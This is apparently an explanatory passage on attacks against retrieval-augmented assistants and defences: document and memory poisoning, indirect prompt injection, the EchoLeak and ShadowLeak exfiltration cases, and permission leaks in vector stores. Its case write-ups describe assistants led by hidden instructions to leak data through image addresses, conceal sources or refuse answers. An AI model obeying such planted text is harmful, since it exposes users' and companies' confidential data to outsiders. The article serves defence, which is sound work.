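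In the original collection, only one of the five passages retrieved for most questions is correct. Extra correct passages displace planted ones and give the model evidence against the false claim. Many company document stores probably resemble the original collection, with, for example, one page about restoring VPN access and perhaps an outdated copy. A subject that several reliable documents cover is much harder to poison, but the protection varies. On MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG still succeeded for 44% of questions with the most correct passages added.

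Retrieving more chunks helps against planted texts only if the extra chunks contain the right answer. When Zou and colleagues raised k, the number of chunks retrieved, to 50 on HotpotQA and kept the number of planted texts at five, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues found most attacks equally effective at every k on the original Natural Questions, because the extra chunks were mostly irrelevant. On the medium version of that dataset, a larger k made CorruptRAG more effective because it let in more of the planted texts.

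Hybrid search combines embedding similarity with keyword matching, which is often scored with a formula called BM25. Zhong and colleagues' passages never reached the top 20 in a BM25 search, even when they were built for BM25. Adding keyword search should therefore make passages aimed at many unrelated questions less effective. It seems less likely to stop a false page about VPN access, because that page naturally contains the words an employee would type.

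Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that scores each retrieved chunk for relevance and reorders the list. Zou and colleagues ran the closest test, attacking a design that uses a small model to assess retrieved text. Their black-box attack still succeeded for 74–78% of questions, down from 91–99%. A relevance check is unlikely to reject a planted page that is entirely about the question.

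Changing the search query weakens attacks more in some systems than in others. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each question before the search, and their attacks still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. The success rate fell to between 52% and 72% against an agent that writes its own searches in several steps. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks were less effective against chat assistants that rewrite each question using the earlier conversation. They attribute this to planted texts matching the original question better than the rewritten one.

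The choice of language model may matter more than any of these settings. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, tested six models against five attacks. These are their results for black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions:

| Model | Repeated a planted answer | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.6% | 48.6% |
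| GPT-5 mini | 6.4% | 93.2% |

GPT-5 mini rarely repeated the planted false answer, but it left almost every question unanswered, so the attack might still have worked for someone who wanted to stop the assistant from answering. Finding out how many of those refusals the planted texts caused would require asking the model the same questions with clean documents. GPT-5 mini is also a small model from 2025, so these results don't show how the strongest current systems behave. Among the ten models that Zhang and colleagues compared, Claude resisted false answers markedly better than the others, though none was immune.

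### Controlling what enters the index

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classified 135 papers by the point at which each attack or defence acts. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 start with the stored content, compared with only four of the 56 defence papers. The counts depend on which papers the survey's experts selected, but the imbalance is too large to be an accident of selection. Many of the other defences look for something unusual about a planted text only after the search has retrieved it.

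Well-written false documents often look like genuine ones. Zou and colleagues tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The planted texts scored much like ordinary ones, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have removed a large share of the genuine documents. Removing exact duplicates made no difference because the planted texts were all worded differently.

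TrustRAG, which uses clustering to find weakly supported passages, did far better in Zhang and colleagues' tests, cutting PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5% and raising the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%. Zhang and colleagues still consider its protection limited, and Xu and colleagues point out that filters of this kind assume the planted text differs from the rest. They may therefore struggle to detect a single planted page that resembles the company's own.

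The company can avoid some of this guesswork by controlling sources. The indexing job could accept VPN instructions only from pages that the IT department has approved, and store each chunk's author and origin alongside its vector. Old tickets and incoming mail could go into a separate index that the assistant never uses for security advice. Ward and Harguess describe outsiders adding documents through exposed upload forms or ordinary submission channels, so those routes need the same checks as the file server.

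This works as long as the approved authors are reliable and their accounts are secure. If an IT employee copies a paragraph from a poisoned web page into the manual, that paragraph then has the department's approval. An assistant that answers from the open web can't approve every author in advance. Even a carefully edited public source is vulnerable. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

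### Answering from each passage separately

When the model reads all the chunks together, one planted text can affect how it interprets the rest. RobustRAG prevents this by having the model answer from each chunk separately and then combining the answers, a defence that Cui and Liu describe as "isolate-then-aggregate".

Suppose the helpdesk retrieves five passages to find out which website restores VPN access. With a clean index, four passages point to the company's own portal and one contains no answer. In the worst case, each planted passage displaces one that points to the portal.

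| Planted passages | Votes for the company portal | Votes for the attacker's site | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

One planted passage can't change the outcome, whatever it contains, because the model processes each passage separately, but two can force a tie. In general, let c be the number of votes for the right answer in the clean index, w the number for the most popular wrong answer, and m the number of planted passages. The right answer is certain to win if c − m > w + m, which simplifies to c − w > 2m.

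RobustRAG needs more elaborate rules than this because free-text answers rarely match word for word, but its guarantee uses the same idea. Xu and colleagues note that it requires the genuine evidence to dominate the malicious evidence. They report RobustRAG's certified accuracy, the share of questions it provably gets right whatever an attacker within the limit writes. This was 69% to 71% on a set of multiple-choice questions and 31% to 38% on the version without choices.

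The condition fails for many ordinary questions. If only one retrieved passage has the right answer, then c is 1, and a single planted passage is enough to break the guarantee. PoisonedRAG's five texts are well beyond the limit. RobustRAG still reduced that attack's success rate from 62% to 31% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but only on average and without a guarantee.

Separate answers also cost more, because five chunks need five model calls before the results are combined. Some questions also need several passages at once. If one page says that a locked account needs a manual reset and another says who performs resets, a model that reads them separately can't connect them.

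### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a planted text gets past these defences, the company has to find it before the next employee asks the same question. Cui and Liu describe two earlier tools that trace a wrong answer to whole chunks. RAGForensics gives a second language model the question, the wrong answer and the retrieved chunks, and prompts it to identify the poisoned ones. The tool removes those, searches again and repeats until the results look clean. RAGOrigin scores each chunk by its similarity to the question, its relation to the wrong answer and its influence on the output, then divides the chunks into suspicious and harmless groups.

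Deleting a whole chunk may throw away useful instructions along with one false sentence. Cui and Liu's own tool, RAGCharacter, looks for the exact words responsible:

1. During normal use, the system logs the question, the retrieved chunks, the full context and the answer.
2. When someone reports a wrong answer, the tool hides one chunk at a time and runs the model again.
3. It takes the chunk whose removal does most to suppress the wrong answer and repeats the test on its sentences, then on shorter phrases.
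4. It keeps cutting the phrase down to find the shortest piece of text that the wrong answer depends on.

In Cui and Liu's example, a user asks for the capital of Australia. One retrieved chunk gives Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted one says that Sydney is the capital. The model answers "Sydney". Searching for "Sydney" would flag two chunks, one of them accurate. Hiding each chunk in turn shows that only the planted one produces the error. Their limits keep the work to roughly 30 model runs a round, for at most three rounds.

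RAGCharacter's score measures how well the text it marks overlaps with the false claim, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaged over the six models, it scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and between 0.69 and 0.96 on MS-MARCO. A version of RAGForensics, adapted for the comparison to mark exact passages, scored between 0.36 and 0.72 on Natural Questions with the four open models, while RAGCharacter scored at least 0.85.

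The test counted only answers that repeated a false claim from a retrieved chunk, so it doesn't show whether the tool can trace a refusal to a blocker document. The method also can't distinguish a deliberate falsehood from an honest mistake, since both produce the wrong answer in the same way. Someone still has to check where the text came from and look for other pages from the same source, because an attacker may have planted several and deleting one leaves the rest in place.

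Tracing begins only after someone notices an error, and it depends on complete logs. Those logs contain copies of everything the assistant retrieved, including any confidential documents, so they need the same access rules as the originals.

### Memory that the agent writes itself

In the examples so far, a person or an indexing job has put the text into the store. An agent with memory also writes to its own store, and nobody in the IT department approves the notes that the helpdesk assistant saves from its sessions.

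Suppose an outsider emails the helpdesk and mentions that the finance department now restores VPN access through a certain website. The assistant that handles the email saves the note "Finance uses this site for VPN resets." Even if the email never comes up again, the assistant can retrieve the note, which now looks like something it learned from experience. When a finance employee loses her VPN connection, the assistant may send her to that website.

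A false note has to meet the same two conditions as a planted document. If the agent searches its memory by similarity, the note must be similar enough to the new request to be retrieved. Some applications load all recent notes into every session, so any recent false note automatically meets the retrieval condition.

An agent's memory can affect its actions as well as its answers. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that store past requests with the steps that solved them, then retrieve similar cases as guides for new tasks. The AgentPoison attack adds malicious cases to this store, which can lead the agent to make particular tool calls. The attacker has considerable access. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker knows the store's contents and the embedding model's weights, and can add records. The attacker doesn't need access to the language model or knowledge of the exact wording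 of future requests, but the attack takes effect only when a request contains a chosen trigger phrase.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AgentPoison could make an ordinary question-answering system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, it succeeded for 99% of questions that contained the trigger, but for only 5% after they added a medium number of correct passages. Against agents with memory, both AgentPoison and attacks designed for document stores had high success rates. The document attacks needed few changes because these agents also choose memories mainly by similarity. A company therefore can't assume that an agent's more complicated design will protect it.

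Xu and colleagues place two other attacks, MINJA and MemoryGraft, in the same group because all three plant records that influence an agent's later retrieval, planning or actions. They recommend testing whether text that enters memory in one session triggers an action in another. A test that clears the memory after every task would miss this. The technology press has also covered the problem. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within about ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

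### Expiry, provenance labels and review

The simplest way to limit the harm from a false note is to delete all notes after a fixed time. If the helpdesk keeps notes for 30 days, an attacker has to reach a victim within that period or plant the note again. The 30 days must be counted from when the information first enters memory. Otherwise, if the assistant writes a fresh summary each time it uses an old note, the false claim gets a new date and may never expire. Deletion also removes useful notes, such as the one about which laptop an employee has, so the company might keep notes of that kind longer than notes about procedures.

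A provenance label records where a note came from. The application could label each note as coming from an employee, an approved manual or outside mail, and refuse to load notes from outside mail into any session that deals with passwords. Ordinary code should write the label, because a model that has just read a hostile email may misstate the note's source. When the assistant combines a manual and an email into one note, the note should carry the label of the less trusted source. Otherwise, an outsider's claim would be treated as company knowledge. Labels also help after an attack, since an administrator who finds one false note can delete everything from the same sender.

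Users can review what the assistant remembers about them. An employee will quickly spot a note that gives her the wrong laptop or department. She is much less likely to know whether a VPN address is right, and if the assistant asks her to approve notes after every session, she may soon approve them without reading. User review therefore suits personal facts and preferences. The people who maintain the manual should review notes about procedures, or the assistant could be barred from saving such notes and made to look up the current page each time.

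## Instructions hidden in content the model reads

The false page about VPN access deceives the employee who reads the assistant's answer. An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection, which places instructions for the model in content it reads. Suppose an outsider emails the helpdesk to ask about opening hours and adds a request that the assistant look up recent password-reset tickets and include them in its reply. If the assistant does so, the outsider has given it an order without having an account.

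### Why the model follows the wrong text

The model reads the outsider's email and the developer's instructions as a single sequence. It generates its output by repeatedly predicting the next token, and no part of it checks who wrote a sentence before that sentence affects the output.

Training makes the model tend to favour some instructions over others. Developers can strengthen that tendency by training it on examples in which the right response is to ignore a command inside a document, but the software never enforces it as a rule. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that models don't do exactly the same thing every time and that attackers can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways.

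Even a low success rate can therefore be enough. If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Identical emails would tend to fail together, so the attacker has to vary the wording, but sending them costs almost nothing. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security.

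Telling the model to ignore every instruction in retrieved text wouldn't work either, because the VPN manual consists of instructions. The assistant is supposed to pass them on, and sometimes to act on them by opening a ticket. A legitimate step in the manual and a hostile request in an email can look alike, and the model can't tell from the words alone whether the writer had the authority to give the instruction.

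### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and named it after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. For example, a web form might look up an employee's tickets by pasting whatever she types in the name field directly into an SQL command. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name could change the command so that it returns everyone's tickets. In both attacks, a program mixes text from an untrusted person with its own instructions.

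SQL injection has a complete fix, the parameterised query. The code sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the user's input separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the placeholder, so it treats every possible input as data to look up.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 the centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. Programmers can enforce the separation between commands and data in a database because the database treats them differently, but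 a language model does not. Detecting injections, marking text as data and training models to prefer the developer's instructions are all attempts to add this distinction.

David C says there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was. Willison and David C agree that the cause is the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, but they disagree about whether the name "prompt injection" helps people understand the problem or misleads them about the remedy.

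David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In the classic confused deputy, a programmer can find and repair the faulty check, but with a language model the developer has to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. When the application calls tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If the company can't accept the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

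SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases faster than protection. A decade of leaks followed before safer defaults made such attacks rare. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. But SQL injection had a better fix, because developers could eventually switch to parameterised queries.

### The first systematic account

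*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. It describes how an attacker could leave instructions on a web page or in a code repository, send them by email, hide them in an image, or persuade a user to paste them into a chat. Before then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The paper also lists attackers' possible goals, including data theft, fraud, control of the application, manipulated answers and disruption of the service.

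The researchers tested these ideas on a mock assistant built on GPT-4, with tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. In one demonstration, the assistant read a hostile email and forwarded the instructions in it to people in the address book, whose own assistants might read them and do the same. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack to its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until a user asked it to read the notes, which reactivated the attack.

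Researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's public chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They put invisible text on their own web page instructing the chatbot to find out the user's real name. One of them, posing as a journalist, asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about his work and later urged him to click a link with his name encoded in it. The researchers had instructed it to be persuasive without specifying how, so an attacker may only need to state a goal.

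Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it accepted the same prompts from a web page. Microsoft had evidently checked what users typed but not the other content that entered the model's context.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not measure how often they worked. Their mock assistant saw only content they had prepared. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs. The models they tested are also long out of date. The study remains useful for its account of the routes attackers can use to get instructions to a model, which still apply to any application that puts outside text in the model's context.

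### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent when the agent combines three capabilities:

- It has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker can influence.
- It can communicate with the outside world.

The helpdesk assistant has all three, since it searches internal documents and old tickets, reads mail from strangers and sends email. Removing any one should stop the theft, but removing each is harder than it sounds.

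The company could keep private data away from attackers by giving outsiders' mail to a separate assistant that searches only public help pages. An attacker who hid instructions in an email would then have nothing worth stealing, provided that this assistant also has no access to notes from employees' sessions. The attacker could still make the assistant open hundreds of tickets or send misleading emails from the company's address.

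Closing the mailbox would not remove all the untrusted content, because old tickets quote emails from outside. An instruction that arrived in March may still be in the index in June. The company would also need the same control over sources that limits poisoned documents, and that control would have the same weaknesses here.

The company could remove the outward channel by having its code reject any email to an address outside the company. The model might still follow the hidden instruction, but the outsider wouldn't receive the tickets. For a staff helpdesk, this is probably the least limiting of the three changes, though the assistant could no longer reply to outsiders. Willison lists 17 cases of this kind of attack between April 2023 and June 2025, involving products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. He reports that the suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly,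 usually by removing the outward channel.

A supplier can do this only for its own product. Willison worries that the Model Context Protocol encourages users to combine tools from different sources. A tool that reads private files and one that fetches web pages may each be acceptable alone, but together they can meet all three conditions, and the suppliers might not know about each other.

Memory can also combine the conditions across sessions. The assistant can save a note from a stranger's email in a session without access to private files, then read it in a later session that has access to them. A reviewer who looked at each session separately would pass both.

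The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to close someone's ticket or give a false answer doesn't need access to private data or a way to send data out.

### How links and images carry data out

Blocking outside email doesn't stop all data from leaving, because displaying the assistant's answer can also send data out. Many chat applications accept answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, and display them as formatted pages. Markdown identifies an image by its web address, so the browser has to request the picture from the server at that address to show it.

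A web address can also contain extra text, such as a search term, which the server receives with the request and can record. If a hidden instruction leads the model to put a ticket's contents in the address of an image on the attacker's server, the employee's browser sends the contents there as soon as it displays the answer, even if the server returns no image.

A link works the same way, except that someone has to click it. A tool that fetches web pages needs no click, because its request carries the address. An assistant that can only read documents and answer questions may therefore still meet the third condition if its chat window loads images from anywhere.

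### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Researchers at the security start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). In January 2025 they found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email.

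Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the finders' own account. The attack ran like this:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business text and contained instructions.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned, and Copilot retrieved the email.
3. The model followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the address of an image in its answer.
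4. The employee's browser tried to load the image and so sent the information to the attacker's server.

The email had to meet the same retrieval condition as a poisoned document, so the researchers wrote it to cover several common workplace subjects. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives staff onboarding and leave of absence as examples. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, so Aim called the attack "zero-click", but she did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the context.

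The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context at that moment. Ravia lists the whole chat history, the material Copilot had fetched from the company's systems, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could not obtain the rest of the mailbox unless Copilot retrieved it too. How much an attacker got would have depended on what the employee was working on.

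Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind and given Copilot a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from its answers, and a browser policy that limited where images could come from. Each had a gap, and the researchers combined the gaps into a working attack. The instructions also kept Copilot from naming the email as a source, so the employee wouldn't have learned where the strange answer came from. As far as Ravia knows, a customer's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

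Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Goldman reports that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix to May, a month before Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a fix, and that it took this long partly because Aim had to explain a new kind of problem to the right teams at Microsoft.

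Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The flaw made data theft possible in a widely used product, but neither Microsoft nor Aim knows of a customer who lost data through it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". That is hard to reconcile with Willison's list, which includes similar attacks on commercial products from two years earlier. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile page or could extract only certain data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction. Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper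 doesn't independently confirm it.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the company should not affect what happens to internal documents, but the model allowed it to. Repairing the link filter doesn't remove that fault, and similar flaws have kept appearing. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an outsider obtain information. This one requires some action by the user and has a severity of 7.1, and Microsoft's assessment was that nobody had exploited it.

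In the ShadowLeak attack, researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail account. Invisible text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address and visit it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the agent made this request from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and her employer's monitoring software might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after the report. There is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

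### Attempts and thefts outside the laboratory

A hidden instruction on a web page leads to data theft only if an agent reads the page, follows the instruction and sends something useful to a person who collects it.

In a study published in April 2026, Google counted prompt injection attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. It searched for well-known phrases from prompt injections, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection, which quote the same phrases.

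Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as instructions to change the tone of the AI's replies. Other site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, tried to get assistants to recommend their business, or told AI systems to stay away. One owner sent AI systems to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, which it described as less sophisticated than the attacks researchers had published. A few pages contained commands to delete files on the reader's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed.

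The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the absolute increase could be small. The search would also have missed attackers who avoid well-known phrases. The archive excludes most social media, everything behind a login, and email, which is how EchoLeak's injection arrived. Google examined the pages but not the agents that visited them, so the study doesn't show whether any injection worked.

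Criminals have begun to use prompt injection. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports injections on live websites, including a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. The scammers wanted to get past the AI reviewer to reach human victims.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The tools are for sale on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Invitations are a particular concern because some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant summarising the week's meetings may read one the user never accepted. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF examples as intended. Forum advertisements are also weak evidence that the tools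 work.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the tools for a wider audience in August. The article draws on Proofpoint's research, so it is not independent evidence of the tools. Proofpoint says most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation rather than observed attacks. It suspects criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

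Confirmed thefts are harder to find. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims. Darktrace and Proofpoint both sell protection against such attacks, so they have little reason to understate the danger, which makes their caution more credible.

A low victim count is less reassuring for these attacks than for ransomware, where the attacker has to contact the victim to get paid. Reddy and Gujral note that an employee hit by EchoLeak would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. With ShadowLeak, the employer might have had no trace of the request. Some of these thefts could have gone unnoticed, though nobody has shown that any did.

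## Retrieval that returns data the user may not see

EchoLeak needed an attacker who had studied Copilot for months, but a company can expose the same kind of material to its own staff without an attacker. Suppose the personnel department keeps a draft redundancy plan that only six managers can open. The helpdesk's indexing job copies the plan into the vector store but not the rule about who may open it. An employee then asks the assistant whether her office is moving. The plan mentions the move, so the search returns two chunks of it, and the answer tells her which teams will lose their jobs.

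### How copied documents lose their access rules

A file server keeps an access control list for each document, which names the people and groups who may open it. A chunk is a new record in another database, and it has no such list unless the developer adds one. This is easy to miss because the indexing job runs under an account that can open every file it indexes. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes storing the permitted roles with every document and searching only the documents that the user's roles allow. The application has to take those roles from the user's login, not from the conversation, where a user could falsely claim to be a manager.

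Stored labels also go out of date. If the labels name individuals and the indexing job runs at midnight, someone who leaves the finance team in the morning can query the team's documents for the rest of the day. Labels that name groups avoid this, since the application can look up the user's current groups at the time of the query. They don't help when someone changes a document's permissions. To cover that case, the application can check with the file server, just before it builds the prompt, whether the user may still open each document that the search returned. The check slows down every answer a little.

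Deleted files cause a similar problem. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on documents stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. They deleted a document and kept asking the same question until the answer changed. Copilot went on using the deleted document for about 164 seconds. When they removed a passage but kept the document, the old text stayed in the answers for about 183 seconds. A system that updates its index only once a night could go on using a deleted file for a day.

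RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that the same delay can turn a brief mistake into a leak. If someone shares a confidential file with the wrong colleague and withdraws access before he opens it, normally no harm is done, but the index may have picked up the file in the meantime. The researchers timed deletions but not withdrawn permissions, so they infer this risk from how the system works.

Their other attacks were possible because any employee can share a document. A false sales report on its own had little effect, because Copilot presented it next to the genuine one with links to both. When they added a claim that the report took priority over all other documents, Copilot used only the false figures. A further sentence made it leave out the citation, and a false confidentiality notice made it refuse to discuss the subject. Each of these attacks, when used alone, took between 74 seconds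 and 12 minutes to have an effect. An attacker could also delete the false report afterwards, so anyone who followed Copilot's link found nothing.

A supplier that runs one assistant for many companies may keep all their documents in a single index, with a customer number on each chunk. A query that leaves out this number searches every customer's documents. With a separate index for each customer, the same mistake is more likely to produce an error, because the query has to name an index. Separate indexes cost more to run when there are thousands of small customers. A supplier that uses a shared index should at least have a single piece of code that adds the customer number, taken from the login, to every query.

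Cached answers can bypass all these checks. Some applications save money by caching answers and reusing them when someone asks a similar question. If a manager asks about the redundancy plan and an employee asks the same thing an hour later, the employee may get the manager's answer without any search taking place. In *SoK: Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, a review of 72 papers, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) list cached answers among the places where these systems leak. They also warn about cached prompts, which may contain private information that later turns up in another person's session. The simplest remedy is a separate cache for each user. A shared cache has to record which documents each answer drew on and check that the next user may open all of them.

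Sometimes the source permissions were wrong before anyone built an assistant. A folder open to the whole company may contain a salary spreadsheet that nobody has noticed in years. The indexing job copies the folder's permissions, so the filter lets the spreadsheet through. Previously an employee had to know where to look, but now the assistant will retrieve it for anyone who asks about pay. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe such mistakes as very common in companies with thousands of employees. The only real fix is to review the source permissions before indexing, starting with folders open to everyone.

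Several people may also read the same answer. If a manager asks the assistant about the redundancy plan in a group chat and the system checks only her permissions, the answer will expose the plan to everyone present. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that retrieval must respect the permissions of all users involved, so the assistant can use only documents that every one of them may open. An email that the assistant drafts raises the same problem, because its recipients will read any retrieved information it includes.

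### Filtering before and after the search

Once the chunks have labels, the application can use them to filter before or after it searches for the nearest vectors. Filtering after the search, or post-filtering, is easy to add to an existing system. The search returns its usual top k chunks, and the application discards those the user may not read. Both methods keep restricted text from the model, provided the filter runs before the application builds the prompt, but post-filtering can leave the model with fewer than k chunks.

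Suppose an employee may read 20% of the chunks, and her access to a chunk is independent of its similarity to her question. Each of the top five chunks then has a 0.2 chance of passing the permission filter. On average, 5 × 0.2 = 1 chunk passes, and the chance that none does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Chunks left from a top-5 result | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 41.0% |
| 2 | 20.5% |
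| 3 or more | 5.8% |

For a third of her questions, the assistant receives no chunks, even if the store holds a good answer that she is allowed to read. The developer can compensate by retrieving more candidates before filtering. To keep k chunks on average when a share σ passes the filter, the search has to return k/σ candidates, which is 25 here. With 25 candidates, fewer than five chunks still pass about 42% of the time. Retrieving 45 reduces that to about 4%.

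Permissions are rarely independent of a query's topic. A question about VPN access will mostly match manuals that every employee can read, while a question about salaries will mostly match restricted files. In *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026) measure this effect by dividing the share of permitted items near the query by the share in the whole store. If an employee may read 20% of the store but only 2% of the chunks near her salary question, the ratio is 0.1. The chance that post-filtering leaves nothing from the top five is then 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Amanbayev and colleagues found almost no link in their data, but they filtered film records by ratings and numbers of votes, so a developer has to measure the ratio again with real users' permissions.

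Pre-filtering limits the search to chunks the user may read, so it should return k chunks whenever at least k are permitted. If the user can read 2,000 chunks, the database can compare the query with all of them and get exact results. With 768 numbers in each vector, that takes about 1.5 million multiplications, which is very little computation. If the user can read several million chunks, the database needs an approximate index.

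A vector index may perform poorly when a search is filtered by permission. A common type called HNSW links each vector to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the query. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) explains that if the search follows only permitted vectors, the remaining network may break into pieces, and the search may miss some good matches. The search can instead pass through forbidden vectors without returning them. This keeps the network connected, but the database takes time to check vectors it can't return, and the search can still stop before it finds enough permitted ones.

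Amanbayev and colleagues tested three widely used systems on up to 2.6 million review embeddings. They measured recall, the share of the true nearest permitted items that a search finds. Strict filters generally reduced recall, whether the system filtered before or after the search. Milvus maintained recall best because it switches to an exact comparison when few items pass the filter. The database extension pgvector often chose an approximate search even when an exact one would have found everything at about the same speed. Under strict filters, an index that divides vectors into clusters sometimes did better than HNSW because it can skip forbidden vectors before comparing them.

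A company whose staff can each read only a small part of the store should therefore filter by permission first, then compare the query with every remaining entry. Post-filtering suits a store that nearly everyone can read in full, because few results are lost. Low recall makes the assistant less useful without exposing restricted data, but a developer who removes the filter to improve the answers does expose it, so the tests should include questions from users with few permissions.

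Some researchers have tried having a language model decide who may see what, which avoids labelling every document. *ARBITER* (2025) reached 85% accuracy with invented roles, and its developers acknowledge that it isn't ready for deployment. A 15% error rate would be unacceptable on a file server. The position paper *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* calls for deterministic rules, which give the same decision every time. It also says that if a model has been fine-tuned (trained further) on company documents, only people who may read all of those documents should have access to it. That would rule out most staff in many companies, whereas a retrieval store can apply a different rule to each document.

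Researchers discuss access control for retrieval more than they test it. Bodea and colleagues scored each proposed protection from 0 to 1 on how prominently it features in papers and how mature the work is. They judged maturity by published code, tests on more than one dataset, and attention to running costs. Access control for vector databases scored 0.65 for discussion and 0.17 for maturity. These scores are based on research papers and are weak evidence about commercial products, where access control may be much further along.

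### Copying a store through questions

Many companies let people question an assistant but not read the documents it uses. A medical chatbot might draw on other patients' consultations, for example, or a publisher might offer answers from a book it sells. But a user can ask the assistant for the documents.

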